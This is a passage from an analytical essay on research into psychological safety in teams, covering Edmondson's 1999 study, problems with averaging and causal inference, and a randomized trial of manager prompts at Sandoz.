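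Defenders of averaging have a strong reply here, because an average can be reliable even when the individual answers are not. With *k* members per team, the reliability of the team's average is

*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

With eight members and an ICC of .39, the reliability of a team's average is about .84. Edmondson's averages therefore distinguished safer teams from less safe ones quite well, which is what a researcher needs to compare 51 teams.

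A reliable average can nevertheless hide what is going on in a particular team. Take two teams of five, scored from 1 to 7:

| | Members' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Team B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 |

Members of Team A share a belief that the team is fairly safe. Team B has four confident members and one who is frightened. If she is the nurse who gave the wrong dose, the error may go unreported even though the team's average is 5. The ICC does not show this division either, because it describes the whole sample, and one divided team among 51 hardly changes it.

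Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Aggregation in Team Research* that researchers who average a quality such as team cohesion assume all members experience the same thing, so that each answer is an imperfect reading of it and disagreement counts as error. The average is a sensible correction if Team B's fifth member is misreading a friendly team, but it hides an accurate answer if her colleagues treat her worse than they treat one another. Researchers could at least report the spread of scores and the lowest score in each team beside the average. The lowest score may matter most when the concern is whether team members will report errors.

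Agreement also doesn't show what members agree about. The ICC for members' ratings of their own team's performance was .35, nearly as high as for safety, but those ratings matched the observers' ratings only loosely. A good mood shared by a team's members will produce a fairly high ICC on both measures.

### Individuals, teams and organizations

"Psychological safety" can describe an individual's feeling, a team's shared belief or an organization's climate. An older line of research, which Frazier and colleagues trace to William Kahn's work in 1990, concerns whether people feel able to be themselves at work without harm to their self-image, status or career. Edmondson's definition concerns the team, and the study of New York schools concerned whole organizations.

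A relationship at one of these levels need not hold at another. Imagine a sales team whose best seller can say whatever he likes because nobody wants to lose him, while weaker sellers stay quiet. If other teams work the same way, individuals who feel safer will sell more. But teams with higher average safety won't necessarily sell more than other teams, because within each team, selling more made people feel safer. Researchers call it a cross-level fallacy to assume that a relationship at one level must hold at another.

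The questionnaire's meaning can also differ between individuals and teams. Clayton (2022), in *Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, studied more than 3,000 project teams and argued that researchers usually test scales for shared beliefs, including psychological safety, on individuals when they should test them on teams. Statements that correlate across individuals may not correlate across teams. Rødsjø, Sjølie and Van Petegem (2024), in *Psychological safety in interdisciplinary virtual student project teams*, used a method that accounts for both levels and found that Edmondson's seven statements fitted a single factor adequately. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only 344 students at one Norwegian university.

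Frazier and colleagues compared results for individuals and groups. The average correlation between psychological safety and performance was .43 for individuals and .29 for groups. For learning behavior, the correlations were .62 and .52. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant, and they concluded that findings at one level apply to the other.

That gives researchers some reason to use both kinds of study, but less than the conclusion suggests. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlation with performance ran from .31 to .56 for individuals and from .20 to .38 for groups, so the true correlations could differ substantially. Taken at face value, the two averages mean that psychological safety shares about 18% of its variation with individual performance and 8% with group performance. The group figure is the more relevant one for a manager who wants better results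 from a team.

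## Does psychological safety cause better performance?

Even if the correlation between psychological safety and performance is accurate, a manager can't tell from it what will happen if she makes her team safer. The popular advice assumes that managers create psychological safety, that psychological safety produces learning behavior, and that learning behavior raises performance.

Each link needs its own evidence, because one can hold while the next fails. A manager might make her team safer, for example, but the team might then discuss its errors without fixing them. To show that managers create safety, researchers have to change what some managers do, preferably managers chosen at random, and see whether their teams become safer than the others. To show that safety produces learning behavior, they have to make some teams safer and see whether those teams then ask for more feedback or discuss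 more errors. To show that learning behavior improves performance, they have to get some teams to do more of it and then measure something, such as defects or sales, that does not depend on the members' opinion of their team.

Edmondson acknowledged in 1999 that her cross-sectional design "prevented a demonstration of causality". Elsewhere in the paper she wrote, less carefully, that the results supported the proposition that safety "affects learning behavior, which in turn affects team performance". The data fit that proposition and several others.

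### What else could produce the correlation

Success may make a team feel safe. A sales team that has beaten its quota for three quarters has few failures to hold against anyone, so its members may truthfully say that taking a risk is safe. Staw (1975), in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, tested a version of this idea by giving groups false feedback about how well they had done. Members who were told their group had done well rated how it worked more favorably. Because the feedback was unrelated to how the groups had really worked, it must have caused the difference in ratings. In the subtitle, Staw called this "a general alternative interpretation of cross-sectional research on organizations". The experiment did not use Edmondson's questionnaire, but it seems good news could just as easily affect how people rate a statement such as "my teammates value my skills".

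Edmondson asked outsiders to rate performance, which removes the effect of team members' moods on the ratings. Success could still be the cause of psychological safety, though, because customers who are pleased with a team's work have probably told the team so.

A good manager or ample resources could also produce both safety and performance. In Edmondson's data, teams with more coaching from their leader and more support from the company, such as information and training, tended to be safer and to get better ratings from observers. Coaching and support together explained 26% of the variation in those ratings, after adjustment for the number of variables, as did learning behavior alone. When she put all three into one equation, the coefficient for learning behavior fell from .80 to .40. Coaching and support added almost nothing to what learning behavior already explained, which she took as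 support for her model. But learning behavior likewise added almost nothing to what coaching and support explained, and 51 teams are too few to separate the effects of three variables that rise and fall together.

Her interviews give some reason to doubt that resources explain everything. The furniture maker's Stain Team kept losing members to other jobs in the plant, which left two or three people to do the work of six, yet it was one of the teams with the most learning behavior. The manager is harder to rule out as an explanation. Margie, a member of the team, recalled that people on it had blamed one another two years earlier, under a different leader and structure.

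Margie's account also illustrates how safety and learning behavior might reinforce each other. When the people next in the production process told her that a part had drips on it, she thanked them and fixed it. In the past, her team would have looked for something those people had done wrong. Each complaint that gets a part fixed gives the next person a reason to speak up. Edmondson proposed that safety helps people take the risks of learning, and that they feel safer when nobody punishes them for it. If she was right, safety does cause learning behavior, but that effect explains only part of the correlation between them.

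### Counting errors

Even objective records can mislead when the people being judged also write them. In a 1996 hospital study, the source of the two nurses' remarks about drug errors, Edmondson found that members of some teams acknowledged errors openly and discussed how to avoid repeating them, while members of other teams kept what they knew to themselves. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 18, while another, whose staff are afraid to report errors, makes 30 and reports 6. The incident log would show a third as many errors on the second ward, although it makes 50% more.

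Relying on reported errors can also hide some of the benefit of psychological safety. Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Psychological safety*, written for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources. In one survey they list, covering 85 departments of an American health system, psychological safety correlated at −.30 with reported medical errors. In another, of 526 South Korean nurses, those who felt safer were somewhat more willing to report errors (.23). If the same was true in the American departments, the safer ones may have had an even larger advantage in actual errors than in reported ones. To find out, researchers would need a count that does not rely on staff reports, such as an independent check of patients' charts.

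### Why a mediation test does not settle direction

Edmondson's best-known evidence for the chain is a mediation test, which checks whether one variable is related to another through an intermediate step. She checked that safety predicted learning behavior and that learning behavior predicted the observers' ratings of performance. She then used safety and learning behavior together to predict performance. Safety's coefficient was .67 on its own, but it fell to .25 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .42) when learning behavior was included. Learning behavior's coefficient, .60, remained significant. She concluded that safety affects performance through learning behavior.

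A nonsignificant coefficient may still be large. The reported *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −.37 to .87, which includes the original .67. The test therefore does not establish how much of the relationship is mediated by learning behavior.

A larger sample would narrow that interval but would not settle the direction. Consider three accounts of the same teams:

- Safety produces learning behavior, which produces performance.
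- Performance produces learning behavior, which produces safety. Good results might buy a team the time to experiment and ask for feedback, and its members might then get used to speaking up.
- Learning behavior produces both safety and performance.

If the relationships are linear and nothing else is involved, all three accounts imply that

*r*(safety, performance) = *r*(safety, learning) × *r*(learning, performance)

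In the 1999 data, the two correlations on the right were .80 and about .52, so each account predicts a correlation of about .42 between safety and performance. The actual figure was .47, so all three accounts, including the popular chain, fit fairly well and to the same degree.

Kim, Lee and Connerton (2020), in *How Psychological Safety Affects Team Performance*, added a second step, team efficacy, a team's confidence that it can do its work. They found that safety was related to performance only through efficacy and learning behavior. Psych Safety's summary praises the paper for "a cleaner causal model than earlier studies", but Capezio and colleagues gave the study a D, their grade for cross-sectional designs. The study found high correlations between safety and both learning behavior (.73) and team effectiveness (.63), but adding a step to the model doesn't show which came first.

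### The Sandoz trial

Unlike a survey, the randomized controlled trial in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) changed the behavior of randomly chosen managers. It took place at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. The fullest account is a chapter of the first author's dissertation, *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025). The researchers randomized 684 teams of office and professional staff, and 544 teams with 4,349 employees had the survey results needed for the analysis. Similar shares dropped out of each group.

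The trial took place in the fall of 2021, during a six-week gap between two of the company's regular surveys. Managers in two groups received an email about psychological safety that urged them to hold regular one-to-one meetings, followed by three reminders. Each group's email came with a different one-page guide. The "needs" guide told managers to find out what mattered to each person in the long term, for instance by asking team members to bring a topic they found meaningful. The "tasks" guide told them to remove whatever kept people from their best work, such as competing goals or faulty technology. Managers in the control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

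The researchers measured team safety by averaging respondents' agreement, from 0 to 100, with two statements: that they feel safe giving colleagues feedback, and that their team values different points of view. They measured safety in the wider organization with the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences".

| Effect compared with the control group, in points | Needs guide | Tasks guide |
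|---|---|---|
| Safety in the team | +1.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Safety in the wider organization | +0.1 (not significant) | −1.2 (not significant) |

The gain of 1.7 points is 14% of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.2. It is small, but so was the intervention, which took a few emails and some extra calendar time. Managers were free to ignore the advice, and the estimate includes those who did. The average team also started at 83 out of 100, which left limited room for improvement.

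The trial does not show that the needs guide works better than the tasks guide, because their effects on team safety differ by only about the statistical error in either estimate. The needs guide had its largest effect on the third of teams that began with the least safety (+4.9), and the tasks guide had its largest effect on the middle third (+2.9). Fernández Castro calls these comparisons exploratory but still infers that teams need to address personal needs first and tasks later, a sequence that no team in the trial received.

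It is also unclear what the needs guide changed. It seems to have increased one-to-one meetings from about 1.4 to 1.8 a month per employee, based on calendar data from 144 teams. But employees in the needs group did not report significantly more conversation about their personal lives or aspirations than the control group. They may have valued the extra time with their boss more than any particular topic.

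The results for the team and the wider organization may differ partly because the statements were worded differently. Fernández Castro concludes that leaders build norms locally, which is plausible. But the statement about the wider organization is the closest of the three to Edmondson's definition, because only it mentions negative consequences, and agreement with it hardly changed. None of the three statements is about admitting a mistake.

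Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2021) first registered the trial publicly, as *Psychological Safety and Engagement in Teams*, on October 11, a month after the first emails but before the final surveys. The registration lists employee engagement and turnover intentions as primary outcomes alongside safety, whereas the dissertation treats only safety as primary. It also describes the control group as receiving an email on the importance of one-to-one meetings. If that is right, the trial compared stronger and weaker encouragement to hold such meetings.

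None of this overturns the main result. Managers were randomly chosen to receive the guide, so differences in personality or past success are unlikely to explain the gain. The trial is good evidence that a company can raise its teams' safety scores a little by prompting managers.

The experiment is not evidence that raising safety improves performance, because the researchers had no objective measure of what the teams produced. Fernández Castro explains that drug innovation can take years to show results and that the teams did work too different for a common measure. The closest substitute was agreement with "I am encouraged to find new and better ways to get things done", which rose by 1.8 points in the needs group. Agreement with a similar statement about taking informed risks rose by 1.1 points, which was not significant, although the text describes both gains as significant. Fewer people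 left the treated teams over the next three months, but that difference was not significant either. The working paper's abstract nevertheless says that safer cultures are associated with "team performance".

Sales or output figures would not have shown whether safety improves performance, because the needs guide also improved employees' opinion of their managers. Ratings of the manager as a role model, and as someone they would recommend to colleagues, rose by 2.0 points, slightly more than team safety did. If sales had also risen, the cause might have been greater safety, the extra meetings or a better relationship with the manager. To attribute the rise to safety, researchers would need an intervention that affects performance only by making people feel safer, and it is hard to think of one.

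### Other experiments and repeated surveys

Stronger designs are rare in this field. Capezio and colleagues graded 89 studies by how well each could support a causal claim. Randomized trials started at A and cross-sectional studies at D, and studies lost a grade for every two weaknesses. Most got a D, and only eight got a B or better, two of them meta-analyses. The reviewers concluded that safety has a large positive relationship with many outcomes but that a causal relationship "can't be confirmed". They were less cautious when they wrote of "compelling evidence" that safety enables people to raise concerns and report mistakes. Their example was a cross-sectional survey of 105 Dutch medical specialists, which they had graded D.

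Even an A can mislead here, because random assignment supports a causal claim only about the thing assigned. In a 2013 experiment by Ashauer and Macan, leaders gave teams mastery goals, which emphasize learning a task over being judged on it. The goals raised psychological safety by .78 of a standard deviation. That is good evidence that goals affect safety, but any link between safety and team performance in the same experiment is only a correlation.

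Experiments may also overstate what managers can achieve. Capezio and colleagues list one in which individuation, or acknowledging what makes a person distinct, raised safety by 1.22 standard deviations. The needs guide at Sandoz drew on the same idea and raised safety by .14. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Sandoz figure is based on the spread of team averages, but the gap is very large. Capezio and colleagues also list a systematic review of 14 healthcare interventions, which found mixed results and few objective measures.

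The longitudinal studies do not establish that psychological safety improves performance. One, graded B, followed 405 American employees for six months and found only weak correlations between safety and staying silent (−.17) or speaking up (.11). Another, graded C, covered 1,790 people in small and medium-sized firms. It found that safety altered the relationship between a firm's entrepreneurial outlook and its performance, which does not mean that safety raises performance.

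A more useful panel study would measure both safety and performance in the same teams several times and estimate two equations:

performance now = *a* × earlier performance + *b* × earlier safety

safety now = *c* × earlier safety + *d* × earlier performance

A positive *b* would fit the popular chain, and a positive *d* would fit the idea that success makes teams feel safe. If both were positive, that would fit a loop. But a good manager who stays throughout the study could also make both positive, so researchers would also have to compare each team with its own usual level.

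Recent panel studies have tracked psychological safety or performance, but not both. Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025), in *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, used data from more than 10,000 healthcare workers and found that people in their first year felt safer than longer-serving colleagues, but that this advantage then eroded. A team may therefore score well partly because it has just hired several people. *How instrumental and emotional co-worker support coevolve through time with psychological safety* describes a three-wave survey of 727 employees of a financial organization, designed to test whether support from colleagues and psychological safety increase each other.

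*Dynamics of Performance in Newly Formed Teams* (Small Group Research, 2026) comes closest on the performance side. It surveyed 49 student project teams four times, four weeks apart, but members rated their own team's performance. The survey did not measure psychological safety, but it measured two related ideas, appreciation from colleagues and fairness in sharing out work. Teams that scored higher on these at the start also rated their initial performance higher, but their ratings did not improve any faster afterwards. In a reversed model, initial performance also predicted initial appreciation and fairness.
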